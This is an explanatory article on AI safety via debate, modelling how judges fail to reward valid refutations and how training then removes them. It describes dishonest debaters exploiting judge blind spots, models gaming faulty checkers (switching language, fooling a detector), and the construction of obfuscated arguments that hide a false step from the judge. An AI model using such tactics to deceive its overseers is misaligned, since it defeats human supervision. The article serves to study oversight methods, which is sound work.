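# Correct refutations that AI debate judges fail to reward

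## Debate training and the judge's verdict

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot easily check. Two models argue about a question, a judge picks the winner, and training rewards each model for winning. Proponents hope that a model facing a capable opponent will learn that it is more likely to win with honest claims than with false ones.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) starts from a limit on what human judgment can teach a model. People can show a model how to do a task. When they can't do the task themselves, they can still rate the model's attempts, and the model learns to produce attempts that rate well (reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training chatbots). Rating stops working when an answer contains a flaw too subtle for the rater to notice. A second model could point out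 the flaw, but it might be mistaken or lying, so the first model should be able to reply. The exchange becomes a debate when the two models continue responding to each other for as long as necessary.

Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), gives the example of a legal contract several thousand pages long. Even expert lawyers would need a very long time to verify it. But if a second model picks out a few suspect lines, a person can quickly judge whether they are flawed, which is easier than searching the whole contract.

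### The 2018 game

Both debaters see the question, and each chooses an answer to state and defend. They may choose the same one. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and the judge reads the whole exchange and names the winner. The judge's instructions could be as brief as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The game is zero-sum, meaning one debater's gain is the other's loss, so neither benefits from going easy on its opponent. After training, a user needs only the opening answer, because the debate served to produce the training reward.

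"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a debate about where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. At this point a human judge would probably prefer Bob's answer, because Bali sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate stops when one side no longer believes another statement could change the judge's mind.

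Irving and colleagues planned to train the debaters by self-play, in which a model improves by competing against itself, as programs had already done in Go and chess. Ideally, this would bring the debaters close to optimal play, where neither could win more often by changing its strategy. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), a blog post that accompanied the paper, says that there was no theoretical guarantee of reaching optimal play and that "humans might simply be poor judges".

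The case for debate's power came from an analogy with complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are to solve. Irving and colleagues replaced the human with a fast algorithm $H$, which reads a question $q$ and the debaters' statements and outputs 1 or 0. In a debate of two statements, Alice says $x$, hoping for a 1, and Bob replies $y$, hoping for a 0. Alice can win exactly when

$$\exists x\, \forall y\; H(q,x,y)=1,$$

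that is, when she has some opening that no reply of Bob's can defeat. Longer debates add more alternations of the same kind. With enough of them, optimal play settles any problem in PSPACE, a very large class that includes perfect play in many board games. A judge who checks single answers with no opponent present reaches only the (probably much smaller) class NP.

In that formula, a refutation is a $y$ that makes $H$ output 0. A reply that shows Alice is wrong but leaves $H$ at 1 does not count as one. The theorem still holds, because whoever proves it can choose a suitable $H$ for each problem. There is much less choice when the judge is a human or whatever model is available.

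### Why lying should lose

In theory, debate training encourages honesty because a capable opponent can expose lies. Suppose one debater, Bob, gives a false answer. Some argument would expose the fault, and his opponent, Alice, should find it because she wants to win and is about as capable as Bob. Bob can defend himself with another lie, but it has to fit everything else the judge knows, and Alice can attack it too. The dispute narrows until it reaches a claim simple enough for the judge to decide directly. The judge decides for Alice, and training makes lies of that sort less likely.

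Irving and colleagues illustrated debate with a game in which two people describe a photograph that the judge cannot see. Alice says truthfully that it shows a cat, and that a small rectangle she has drawn contains the cat's green eye. Bob, who has claimed that it shows a dog, says the green is a blade of grass. Alice answers that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Each debater may reveal one pixel, which shows the photograph's true color at that point, so Bob eventually runs out of plausible explanations. The honest side usually won in informal play.

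*AI Safety via Debate* (2018) rests its argument on the central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and states that whether this is true in any given setting is an empirical question. *FindTheFlaws* (2025), a collection of annotated errors for research on supervision, restates the idea as a hypothesis that in many domains it may be easier to identify flaws in false statements than to verify true ones directly.

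For a refutation to succeed in a debate, the opponent has to find it and the judge has to credit it. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) says that exposing a flaw is useful "only if the judge recognizes it as such". A debater can find a flaw, state it correctly, and still lose. Because the reward follows the verdict, training then gives that debater no reason to make the same argument again.

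A hypothetical example shows how much depends on the judge. Suppose that when Bob lies, Alice finds a valid refutation in 90% of debates, and the judge gives her the verdict in 30% of those (the refutation's credit rate). When she has no valid refutation, she offers a spurious critique, an objection that does not show the answer to be wrong, and this also wins 30% of the time, whether or not Bob is lying. A lying Bob then loses 27% of debates to valid refutations and 3% to spurious critiques. An honest Bob also loses 30%, all to spurious critiques. Bob therefore has no reason to be honest, and making Alice better at finding flaws would not give him one. He would have a reason only if valid refutations had a higher credit rate than spurious critiques.

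In the one machine experiment in the 2018 paper, the judge was an image classifier that had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random. When an honest debater and a liar each committed to a digit and took turns choosing the pixels, the honest debater won on 88.9% of images. The judge's mistakes on random pixels were scattered fairly widely, but the lies that succeeded in debate clustered on 8 and 9. The experimenters counted a win for the liar if any of the nine false digits worked, so the liar's results came from wherever the judge was weakest. Irving and colleagues thought the likely cause of the clustering was a rule that let debaters reveal only non-black pixels. The natural way to refute "it's an 8" is to show black where an 8 would be white, and the rule prevented the honest debater from doing this.

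### Valid, persuasive and checkable

Validity, checkability and persuasiveness are separate properties of a refutation. A refutation is valid if it correctly shows the claim to be wrong, regardless of who judges it. It is checkable if the particular judge could work out whether it is valid with the time, tools and knowledge available. It is persuasive if that judge awards it the verdict, and this is the only one of the three properties that the reward measures.

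In an invented example, a debater offers a short program that should return the largest number in any list of whole numbers. The program starts with a record of zero and replaces it whenever it finds a larger number. The opponent points out that for the list −3, −5 the program returns 0, which is not in the list. The objection is valid, and anyone who can follow a few lines of code can confirm it by hand. If the judge does so and rules against the program, debate has worked as intended.

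Another judge reads the same valid, checkable objection but decides that negative numbers are a technicality. This judge likes the program's tidy comments and rules in the program's favour.

Now suppose the program plans delivery routes, and the opponent supplies a list of 4,000 addresses on which it fails. A judge who cannot run code has no practical way to confirm this. If the judge is suspicious and sides with the program, the refutation was valid but neither checkable nor persuasive, as often happens with long or technical arguments. If the judge is trusting and sides with the opponent, the verdict is correct but poorly justified, because the same judge would have ruled the same way on 4,000 addresses that the program handles correctly. That critique would have been persuasive but not valid. Even when a claim is checkable, the judge has to check it. An opponent might falsely claim that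 the largest-number program breaks when a number appears twice, which a judge could disprove in ten seconds but might accept without testing.

Judges in real debates also fail to reward correct refutations. For *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026), the research group Arcadia Alignment ran debates and, to save money, gave the models no private space to think before speaking. A critic would often announce a few "flaws", realise that they were not flaws, and only then reach a real one. By that point, the group notes, the judge is very suspicious, so the valid objection is less persuasive than it would have been on its own.

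Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, make a similar separation in their mathematical model of debate. They propose measuring a debate design's quality by the accuracy of its most persuasive answer. By that measure, a design can fail even if the debaters play perfectly.

### One flaw should be enough

Irving and colleagues wanted exposing a flaw in just one of the opponent's arguments to be enough to win an AI debate, however many other arguments there are. In ordinary competitive debating, by contrast, judges penalize speakers who leave some of the opponent's arguments unanswered.

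The rule that Alice may challenge just one of Bob's points keeps debates short. If Bob supports his answer with ten points and Alice must answer them all, with support for each reply, the debate soon becomes too big for anyone to judge. Under the rule, she picks the one point she thinks is false, and the debate follows that line of argument until it reaches a claim the judge can settle. The rule should also discourage Bob from padding his case, because he can lose on any point he adds.

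Only the judge can enforce the rule that a debater wins by showing that one of the opponent's points is misleading, and the authors describe how this might go wrong. Bob makes one emotionally convincing point and one less convincing point, and Alice shows that the less convincing one was misleading. Alice has won under the rule, but the judge may be tempted to keep believing Bob because she didn't rebut his emotionally convincing point.

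The judge may fully agree with Alice that the weaker point was misleading and still not let it decide the debate. People often support true conclusions with some bad arguments, so a judge trying to work out which *answer* is more likely to be right has good reason to weigh the arguments that have not been refuted. The one-flaw rule instead requires the judge to punish an exposed falsehood whether or not the rest of the case looks sound. Irving and colleagues expected that human judges might find this unintuitive and need explicit instruction. They also suggested telling judges to penalise misleading behaviour even when doing so leaves the original question unanswered.

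Arguments that add up many pieces of weak evidence make the rule harder to apply, since no single piece is meant to be conclusive. The authors suggested that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater overstated it. They said that such debates would need to be tested in experiments before anyone could trust them. More generally, they expected the behaviour of imperfect debaters to depend critically on the judge's instructions, especially on how much the judge values hearing a better argument compared with having flaws pointed out.

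### Proposer, critic and frozen judge

Many later experiments changed the debate format, some by assigning the positions in advance. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), for example, gave one debater a true statement to defend and the other a false one. Much of the 2026 work on debate as a source of rewards instead uses a proposer-critic format, in which the proposer gives an answer and defends it, the critic responds, and the judge rules on whether the answer is correct. Some versions give the proposer a rebuttal. The usual comparison is consultancy, where the proposer argues for its answer and no critic replies.

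The critic's incentives differ between papers. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) lets the critic agree or disagree with the proposer, so both can be right or both wrong. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) keeps the two opposed, as in the original debate game. One model plays both roles and learns from both. The proposer solves a mathematics problem, the critic reads the visible solution and writes a critique, and a weaker model votes eight times on whether the proposer wins. If the proposer's share of the votes is $r$, the critic receives $1-r$, so a result of six votes out of eight gives the proposer 0.75 and the critic 0.25, before any penalties for length or formatting. The critic therefore gets a higher reward when the judge rejects the answer, even if the answer is right.

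Kenton and colleagues also used a frozen judge, one that receives no updates while the debaters train. In the debate runs, they used the ground-truth answers only for measurement. This setup imitates a plausible future in which an older model supervises the training of a newer and stronger one. Irving and colleagues had fixed their digit classifier for a related reason: training the judge alongside the debaters would assume access to the truth, which debate is meant to do without. The drawback of a frozen judge is that the debaters can learn to exploit mistakes it cannot learn to correct. Carro and colleagues, like others in the field, call this exploitation judge hacking.

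The one-flaw rule does not fully apply to this format, because Kenton and colleagues told the judge to rule on the proposer's final answer, not the reasoning behind it. A critic who exposes a false step may not have refuted the answer, since bad reasoning sometimes produces the right number. The judge may then have to derive the correct answer independently to decide who should win. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that this is significantly harder than spotting a local error and loses some of debate's theoretical advantage.

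## How training removes a refutation the judge does not credit

Each round of debate training makes each of the critic's possible replies slightly more or less likely, depending on how often it wins. In a simple model of this process, a critic that starts out giving valid refutations can end up almost never giving them, even though the judge stays the same and the critic can still find the flaws.

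### The update rule

Suppose the proposer has given a false answer, and the critic's possible replies fall into a few kinds. Let $p_i$ be the share of kind $i$, meaning the probability that the critic replies in that way, and let $r_i$ be its credit rate. The critic's overall win rate is the average credit rate, weighted by the shares:

$$\bar r=\sum_j p_j r_j.$$

A language model chooses between options by giving each one a score (a logit) and converting the scores into probabilities. In the simplified model each kind of reply has a single score $\eta_i$, and $p_i$ is proportional to $e^{\eta_i}$. Policy gradient methods, the usual family of algorithms for reinforcement learning on language models, adjust the scores in whatever direction raises the average reward fastest. Which direction that is depends on how one measures the size of an adjustment. Natural policy gradient measures it by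 how far the probabilities move. Each score then rises at a rate equal to its credit rate (plus a constant that is the same for every kind and has no effect), and the shares follow

$$\frac{dp_i}{dt}=p_i\,(r_i-\bar r),$$

where $t$ is training time, in units that depend on the learning rate. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, derive this for a model that mixes several fixed behaviours. It is the replicator equation of evolutionary game theory, in which strategies that do better than the population's average spread.

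Kinds of replies that win more often than the critic's average become more common, and those that win less often become rarer. A reply's validity affects the equation only through its credit rate $r_i$, so a valid refutation and a nonsensical one with the same $r_i$ grow or shrink at the same relative rate.

The solution is that $p_i(t)$ is proportional to $p_i(0)\,e^{r_i t}$. For any two kinds of reply,

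$$\ln\frac{p_i(t)}{p_j(t)}=\ln\frac{p_i(0)}{p_j(0)}+(r_i-r_j)\,t.$$

Real training moves in separate steps, not continuously, but the rule is nearly the same. *Elementary Analysis of Policy Gradient Methods* (2024) gives the natural-gradient version. Each step multiplies an option's probability by exp(step size × advantage), where the advantage is the option's reward minus the average reward, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to one.

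### A worked example

In an example with invented numbers, a critic responds to a false claim in one of three ways. In 50% of debates it gives a valid refutation, which the judge credits 30% of the time. In 10% it makes a spurious critique, which the judge credits 60% of the time. In the other 40% it concedes that the claim is true and always loses.

| Training time | Valid refutation | Spurious critique | Concession | Critic's win rate |
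|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10% | 40% | 21% |
| 2.3 | 56% | 22% | 22% | 30% |
| 5.4 | 46% | 46% | 7% | 42% |
| 10 | 20% | 79% | 1% | 54% |
| 20 | 1% | 99% | under 0.01% | 60% |

Valid refutations become more common early in this run, then less common after time 2.3. At first the critic concedes so often that its average win rate is only 21%, so training favors a refutation that wins 30% of the time. By time 2.3 the critic's average win rate has reached 30%, and from then on a valid refutation does worse than average. Anyone who stopped the run at that point would conclude that training was teaching the critic to refute false claims.

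The valid refutation starts out five times as common as the spurious critique, but the logarithm of that ratio falls by $0.6-0.3=0.3$ per unit of time, so the two are equally common at $t=\ln 5/0.3$, or about 5.4. This time depends on the gap between the credit rates, not on how high they are. The two would also be equally common at that time if the judge credited valid refutations at 0.6 and spurious critiques at 0.9, even though it would then be crediting most valid refutations.

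A critic that stops making a refutation may still be able to make it. Barzdukas and colleagues used Gemma 3 1B, a small open model, to show the difference between losing an ability and no longer using it. They first trained the model to answer multiple-choice questions as one of two characters, with roughly equal probability. "Alice" answered correctly when a question carried the label A and refused when it carried the label B, and "Bob" did the reverse. They then ran reinforcement learning on the A questions alone, rewarding correct answers. After this, the model answered as Alice every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on A questions and fell from 40% to zero on B questions, although the two sets were identical apart from the label. The experimenters had deliberately made the two characters distinct, so a critic with less distinct habits may not switch as completely.

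### Plain policy gradient

Plain policy gradient measures an adjustment by how far the scores move, and this brings in an extra factor of $p_i$:

$$\frac{d\eta_i}{dt}=p_i\,(r_i-\bar r).$$

The model seldom tries a rare reply, so it learns about that reply slowly. In the worked example, the valid refutation's score initially rises at a rate of 0.045 and the spurious critique's at 0.039, so the valid refutation briefly gains on the critique. When the equations are solved numerically, the two draw level at about time 27 instead of 5.4. But Barzdukas and colleagues proved that under plain policy gradient, too, the share of every behaviour with less than the highest reward eventually goes to zero.

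The two methods treat ties differently. Under natural policy gradient, two replies with the same credit rate keep their original ratio throughout training. Under plain policy gradient, if both have the highest credit rate, the one that started out more common increases its lead. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) found the same winner-take-all pattern in its analysis of GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a widely used method that samples several answers to one prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (Huang, Xu and Li, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions on step size and answer length, GRPO and two of its relatives will probably concentrate almost all of a model's probability on a single strategy for each problem. A valid kind of refutation can therefore vanish because another valid kind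 was more common at the start, so its disappearance alone doesn't prove that the judge has a blind spot.

The extra factor also makes mistakes slow to undo. Suppose that at time 20 in the worked example, when the valid refutation's probability is down to about 1%, someone replaces the judge with one that credits valid refutations at 0.6 and spurious critiques at 0.3. The valid refutation needs about 15 more units of time to become as likely as the spurious critique again under natural policy gradient, and about 149 units under plain policy gradient starting from the same point.

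Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, showed this slowness in matching pennies, a game in which one player wins by choosing the same side of a coin as the opponent. The opponent played heads for the first 40% of the rounds, then tails. A player learning by plain policy gradient adapted slowly after the switch. When they added a third option that always lost, this player's shortfall against the best fixed choice grew in proportion to the length of the game, while the shortfall stayed constant for a player using the exponential rule above.

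Neither method can bring back a reply whose share is exactly zero, whatever the judge does. Rad and colleagues make this point about correct solutions that a model never samples, which training can't amplify.

### What a penalty toward the starting model preserves

Developers often subtract a penalty from the reward when a model drifts away from its starting point. The usual measure of drift is the KL divergence, which is zero when the new probabilities match the old ones and grows as they separate. If $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, training now maximises

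$$\sum_i p_i r_i-\beta\sum_i p_i\ln\frac{p_i}{p_i(0)}.$$

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) includes a proof that the best shares are proportional to $p_i(0)\,e^{r_i/\beta}$. With $\beta=0.1$, the weights in the worked example are $0.5e^{3}$ for the valid refutation, $0.1e^{6}$ for the spurious critique and 0.4 for the concession, so their final shares are about 20%, 79% and 1%.

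Those shares also appear in the table's row for time 10. The formula is the earlier solution with $1/\beta$ in place of $t$, so in this model the penalty has the same effect as stopping natural policy gradient early. Regardless of which replies are valid, it preserves the starting model's ratio between any two that the judge credits equally and shifts every other ratio toward the reply the judge credits more. The valid refutation still makes up a fifth of the critic's replies here because it was common to begin with. If it had started at 5% and the spurious critique at 55%, the same penalty would have left the valid refutation with less than half a percent.

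A stronger penalty would help. The valid refutation stays more common than the spurious critique only if $\beta$ is above $0.3/\ln 5$, or about 0.19. At $\beta=1$, the critic ends up giving the valid refutation in 54% of debates and the spurious critique in 14%, but it still concedes to a false answer in 32%, so training with a penalty this strong achieves rather little.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) states that a KL penalty prevents collapse because it keeps the probability of every action the starting model might take above zero. Huang and colleagues prove that under any fixed penalty of this type, a large enough reward gap pushes nearly all the probability onto one strategy. Both results hold, because a probability can be above zero and still be too small to matter. With $\beta=0.02$, the valid refutation in the worked example ends with a probability of about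 1.5 in a million, so nobody reading the critic's output would see it. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes collapse to the objective itself, because maximising average reward creates the pressure to collapse and the KL term only opposes it.

### Random mistakes and blind spots

A judge can make many mistakes without removing valid refutations from the critic's repertoire. Suppose some fault reverses each verdict at random with probability $e$. A reply with credit rate $r_i$ now wins with probability

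$$(1-e)\,r_i+e\,(1-r_i)=e+(1-2e)\,r_i.$$

The added $e$ is the same for every reply, so it doesn't affect training. The gaps between credit rates shrink by the factor $1-2e$, so with $e=0.2$ natural policy gradient runs at 60% of its former speed. The same reply remains the best as long as $e$ is below one half.

A blind spot lowers the credit rate of one kind of valid refutation without affecting the others, so it can make that kind less likely to win than a spurious critique. Compare two hypothetical judges. The first would be perfect except that it reverses 20% of its verdicts at random, so it credits 80% of valid refutations and 20% of spurious critiques. The second credits 95% of refutations that point out an algebra error and 15% of spurious critiques, but only 5% of refutations that depend on counting cases. If 45% of the critic's replies are algebra refutations, 5% are counting refutations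 and the rest are spurious, the second judge is wrong 14.5% of the time, against 20% for the first. But when an answer's only flaw is a miscount, the critic wins three times as often under the second judge with a spurious critique as with the correct refutation, while the first judge still favors the correct refutation.

Rad and colleagues test how random error affects training in a setting without debate. Their model writes programs, and an automatic checker marks them. They summarise the checker's accuracy as $J$, the rate at which it accepts correct programs minus the rate at which it accepts incorrect ones. If the checker reverses verdicts at random with probability $e$, $J$ equals $1-2e$, the same factor as above. Their analysis of GRPO predicts that a model improves when $J$ is positive, drifts when $J$ is zero and gets worse when $J$ is negative. As long as $J$ stays positive, noise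 should change how fast the model learns but not the final result.

Researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on about 10,000 Python problems and reversed the checker's verdicts at chosen rates. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of held-out problems.

| $J$ | Correct programs rejected | Incorrect programs accepted | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
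| 0.7 | 10% | 20% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 50% | 60% | 0.16% |

The direction of learning changed where the theory predicted, and a checker slightly worse than a coin toss nearly destroyed the model's ability. The claim about the final result has weaker support because the noisy runs were still behind when training stopped after 1,410 steps, and Rad and colleagues say they can't tell where those runs would have ended.

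Other experiments show that noise is harmless only up to a point. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of faulty automatic rewards. In one, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72% on a mathematics test after training with the rewards reversed on 40% of questions, against 76% with clean rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed in the same study when only 30% were reversed, although $J$ was still 0.4. A KL penalty also removes the guarantee, because the final shares then depend on the size of the reward gaps. With the penalty, noise can protect a valid refutation from a bad judge. Adding 20% random reversals to the worked example, with $\beta$ still at 0.1, leaves the valid refutation with 43% of replies instead of 20%, because the noise shrinks the reward gap in favour of the wrong reply.

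The reversals in Rad and colleagues' experiment did not depend on what the program looked like, so no type of correct program did worse than another. Their results therefore support the claim about random error but are not evidence about blind spots. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested systematic errors by training small models on sums of decimal numbers, using a checker with faults they had designed.

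Some of these checkers wrongly rejected correct answers, as a judge with a blind spot does, but this did surprisingly little damage. When the checker rejected every correct answer in a common mathematical format, the model switched to another format and ended up about as accurate as usual. Even a checker that rejected all answers in English only delayed learning. One model switched to Chinese, and another fooled the language detector with repetitive English words. Egashira and colleagues note that the outcome would be different if the checker rejected every answer in some domain, because the model would then have nothing to learn from in that domain.

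Wrongly accepting incorrect answers did much more harm. When a checker accepted anything containing the word "Certainly", the model's accuracy levelled off lower than usual. When the accepted word was "python", the model began writing code-like text followed by an arbitrary number, and Gupta and Joshi report that its accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a clean checker. A checker's initial error rate poorly predicted the harm. Accepting near misses on both sides of the right answer did less harm than accepting them on only one side, even though the one-sided checker made fewer mistakes at the start.

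This qualifies the contrast between random and systematic error in debate. If a judge overlooks a refutation because of how the critic phrased it, the critic may learn to phrase it better, which is a good result. Training may remove the refutation when the judge fails to credit it in any form the critic can produce, and this is most likely when a spurious critique that wins more often is also available. Both conditions hold in the worked example.

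Egashira and colleagues also found cases that the replicator equation would get wrong. Passwords that were rare at first and tended to appear in incorrect answers became rarer during training, even though the checker accepted every answer that contained them. Under the equation, a reply that always wins must become more common. In a real network, an update that favours one answer also shifts the probabilities of similar answers, and training uses only a few samples of each prompt. A spurious critique that would fool the judge every time may therefore never become common. According to Gupta and Joshi, Rad and colleagues' theory has no counterpart for errors that depend on the content of the response, so applying the replicator equation to blind spots is an extrapolation.

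### Groups in which every reply loses

GRPO and similar methods train a model on the differences in reward within a group of replies to the same prompt. They subtract the group's average reward from each reply's reward and usually divide by the standard deviation. When every reply loses, each reward equals the average, so the model learns nothing from that group. Some versions of the method discard such groups.

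Suppose the judge credits a valid refutation 5% of the time, and the critic gives eight valid refutations of the same false answer. If the verdicts are independent, all eight lose with probability $0.95^8$, or about 66%. In most of the other cases, exactly one wins. Training then favours whatever set it apart from the other seven, perhaps its wording or length. This doesn't make valid refutations more common, because all eight were valid.

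A larger group of replies is more likely to contain a win. With 64 replies, the chance that all of them lose is under 4%. Asking the judge to vote several times on each reply, as Kenton and colleagues did, also breaks ties. Neither method helps if the judge never credits the refutation, because more replies or votes still produce no wins.

If no critique in a group wins, the critic doesn't change. But a single win for a spurious critique teaches the critic to stop making the valid refutations that lost. For example, if seven valid refutations lose and one spurious critique wins, the standard GRPO formula gives the spurious critique an advantage of about $+2.6$ and each valid refutation about $-0.4$.

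### What the proposer learns

A second illustrative model shows how strong the proposer's incentive to be honest is once the critic has finished learning. The model assumes that a valid refutation exists only when the proposer's answer is false, and that this refutation wins with probability $q$. It also assumes that the critic's best spurious critique wins with probability $s$ against any answer.

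Against a true answer the critic has to use the spurious critique, so an honest proposer wins with probability $1-s$. Against a false answer the critic uses whichever reply works better, so a lying proposer wins with probability $1-\max(q,s)$. Honesty's advantage is the difference:

$$(1-s)-\bigl(1-\max(q,s)\bigr)=\max(0,\;q-s).$$

In the worked example, the judge credits valid refutations at a rate of $q=0.3$ and spurious critiques at a rate of $s=0.6$. The proposer wins 40% of debates whether it tells the truth or lies. Raising $q$ to 0.5 changes neither win rate, because the critic still does better with the spurious critique. If $q$ reaches 0.8, a lying proposer wins only 20% of debates, so it does better by telling the truth. Making the judge harder to fool also favors honesty. If $q$ stays at 0.3 and $s$ falls to 0.2, an honest proposer's win rate is 10 percentage points higher than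 a liar's.

The result depends on strong assumptions. The critic always finds the valid refutation when there is one, gives only one kind of reply in each debate and has learned which kind works best. The proposer can't improve its chances with a rebuttal. If the critic finds the refutation only a fraction $f$ of the time, the advantage becomes $f\max(0,q-s)$.

The most doubtful assumption is that a spurious critique works equally well against true and false answers. Let it win with probability $s_T$ against true answers and $s_F$ against false ones. The proposer's advantage from honesty is then $\max(q,s_F)-s_T$. A judge with some independent sense of the right answer will be harder to turn against a true one. If $s_F=0.7$ and $s_T=0.5$, the proposer gains 20 percentage points by being honest, even if the critic never makes a valid critique. The opposite can happen when the truth is surprising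 or hard to defend. With $s_T=0.7$, $s_F=0.5$ and $q=0.6$, the critic does better against false answers by refuting them correctly, but the proposer still gains 10 points by lying.

A partly trained critic can also give liars an advantage over honest proposers. In the worked example, suppose the critic starts by conceding to true answers 90% of the time and making spurious critiques of them 10% of the time. It then beats a liar in 21% of debates and an honest proposer in 6%, so honesty raises the proposer's win rate by 15 points. By time 10, if the critic has trained equally on true and false answers, it beats the liar 54% of the time and the honest proposer 59% of the time. The honest proposer now does worse because a fifth of the critic's replies to false answers are still valid refutations, which are less likely to win than spurious critiques. Without a penalty, this disadvantage fades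 as the valid refutations disappear. A KL penalty of 0.1 stops the critic at exactly this point and makes the disadvantage permanent.

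## Refutations that are too hard for the judge to check

Even a careful, unbiased judge can often fail to credit valid refutations, because some take more time or knowledge to confirm than the judge has. The clearest case is when the critic is sure that the proposer's argument contains an error but doesn't know where it is.

### Obfuscated arguments

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes trials in which people debated physics problems before a human judge. The judges had passed a short test of attentiveness and critical reasoning, but each had got at least one easy physics question wrong, so they could follow an argument without already knowing the answer. Dishonest debaters found several tricks, such as evading questions and changing the meaning of a word halfway through. The researchers changed the rules to counter each of these tricks, but they had no fix for what they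 called obfuscated arguments.

An obfuscated argument is a long argument for a false answer in which only a few steps are wrong. Both debaters know that the answer is false, but neither knows which steps are wrong. The honest debater can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, this debater "can do no better than random guessing" when choosing a step to challenge.

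Barnes and Christiano use formal logic to show how someone can build such an argument without knowing where its error is. Suppose the proposer wants to defend a false claim F. The proposer picks a statement A that has about a 50% chance of being true, then makes two claims, first that A is true and second that A implies F. In logic, "A implies F" is false only when A is true and F is false. Since F is false, the second claim is false if A is true, and the first is false if A is false. Exactly one of the two is therefore false, and nobody can tell which without knowing whether A is true. The proposer can then split each claim again, using a slightly different form that turns a true claim into two true ones and a false claim into one true and one false. After seven rounds of splitting, there are 128 claims, and only one is false.

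A more familiar example is RSA-2048, a number with 617 digits. Quick tests show it is not prime, but nobody has found its factors. A dishonest debater who says it is prime can pick some number X and claim that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above X. At least one of those claims is false, but a critic who could reliably say which would be able to factor the number. Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate in practice, because the critic could explain to the judge that factoring a number is much harder than testing whether it is prime, so failing to produce a factor doesn't show that the number is prime.

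The judge had no such clue in the physics arguments. To build one, a debater looks for a subclaim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right and about 50% likely if it is wrong. It also has to sound like something an honest debater would say. The debater argues that the subclaim is true and that it supports the answer, then defends it with another subclaim chosen the same way. After many repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to support almost anything. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, this worked for every physics question they were studying. But they had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the errors, so their report gives no success rate.

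### One error in 100 steps

In a hypothetical debate, the proposer defends a false answer with a 100-step argument that fails if any step is wrong, and one step is. The critic truthfully says that there is an error somewhere, but gives each step the same 1% chance of being the wrong one. The judge has time to check only five steps, chosen at random, and checks them perfectly. In 95% of such debates, the judge finds no error.

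Now suppose the answer is true and all 100 steps are correct. A dishonest critic can make the same objection in the same words. The judge checks five steps and again finds nothing wrong. The two debates look alike unless the judge happens to pick the bad step in the first one.

If the judge starts out thinking the argument is equally likely to be sound or flawed, checking five steps and finding them all correct raises the probability that it is sound from 50% to $1/(1+0.95)$, or about 51%. Fifty correct steps raise it to 67%, and it takes 89 to reach 90%. By then the judge has checked most of the argument, so debate has saved little work.

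The effect on training follows from the judge's policy. Suppose the judge rules against the argument after finding an error, and otherwise sides with the critic with probability $c$. The critic's objection wins with probability $0.05+0.95c$ when it is right and $c$ when it is wrong. The difference is

$$0.05\,(1-c),$$

so the proposer can gain at most 5 percentage points by being honest. A judge who trusts long arguments ($c=0$) accepts 95% of the flawed ones. A judge who distrusts them ($c$ close to 1) rejects nearly all the sound ones. Under the trusting judge, the critic's truthful warning wins only 5% of debates, so training will tend to remove it.

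Real judges also make mistakes about single steps. In the honest arguments that Barnes and Christiano published for comparison, the debaters' largest disagreement about a step at the end of a branch was between roughly 100% and 96%. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to favor the honest side, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to expect. A judge who wrongly rejects one correct step in 50 would find at least one supposed error in a sound 100-step argument 87% of the time, even with time to check every step.

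*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) outlines how a developer might argue that a system trained by debate is safe. The case includes the claim that a short debate gives the same result as expanding and examining the whole argument. According to the sketch, obfuscated arguments are the main way this claim could fail.

### Knowing the flaw but not being able to explain it

A critic may know that a step in an argument is wrong but be unable to show the judge why. Barnes and Christiano point out that experts can justifiably be 90% confident in an answer much more often than they can write an argument for it that a layperson could verify step by step. Experts use concepts that the layperson lacks, and they often trust those concepts because of experience rather than because they derived them from simpler principles.

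In the comments below the report, Barnes gave the example of someone who has solved many physics problems and feels that one approach will get messy and another will be cleaner. The feeling may be reliable, but it is hard to defend in a debate. She thought debate probably works poorly for knowledge that comes from finding patterns in data rather than from step-by-step reasoning. Much of a language model's knowledge comes from such patterns.

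The same difficulty can apply to an argument as a whole. An expert may recognise the form of an obfuscated argument, but this helps only if they can explain their suspicion to the judge. The explanation is easy in the RSA-2048 example but wasn't easy in the physics problems.

A critic that can't find the error might find it with more computing power, and the judge could then settle the debate by checking one step. More computing power won't help a critic that has already found the error but can't explain it. That critic needs a judge who knows more, or a better way of teaching the judge.

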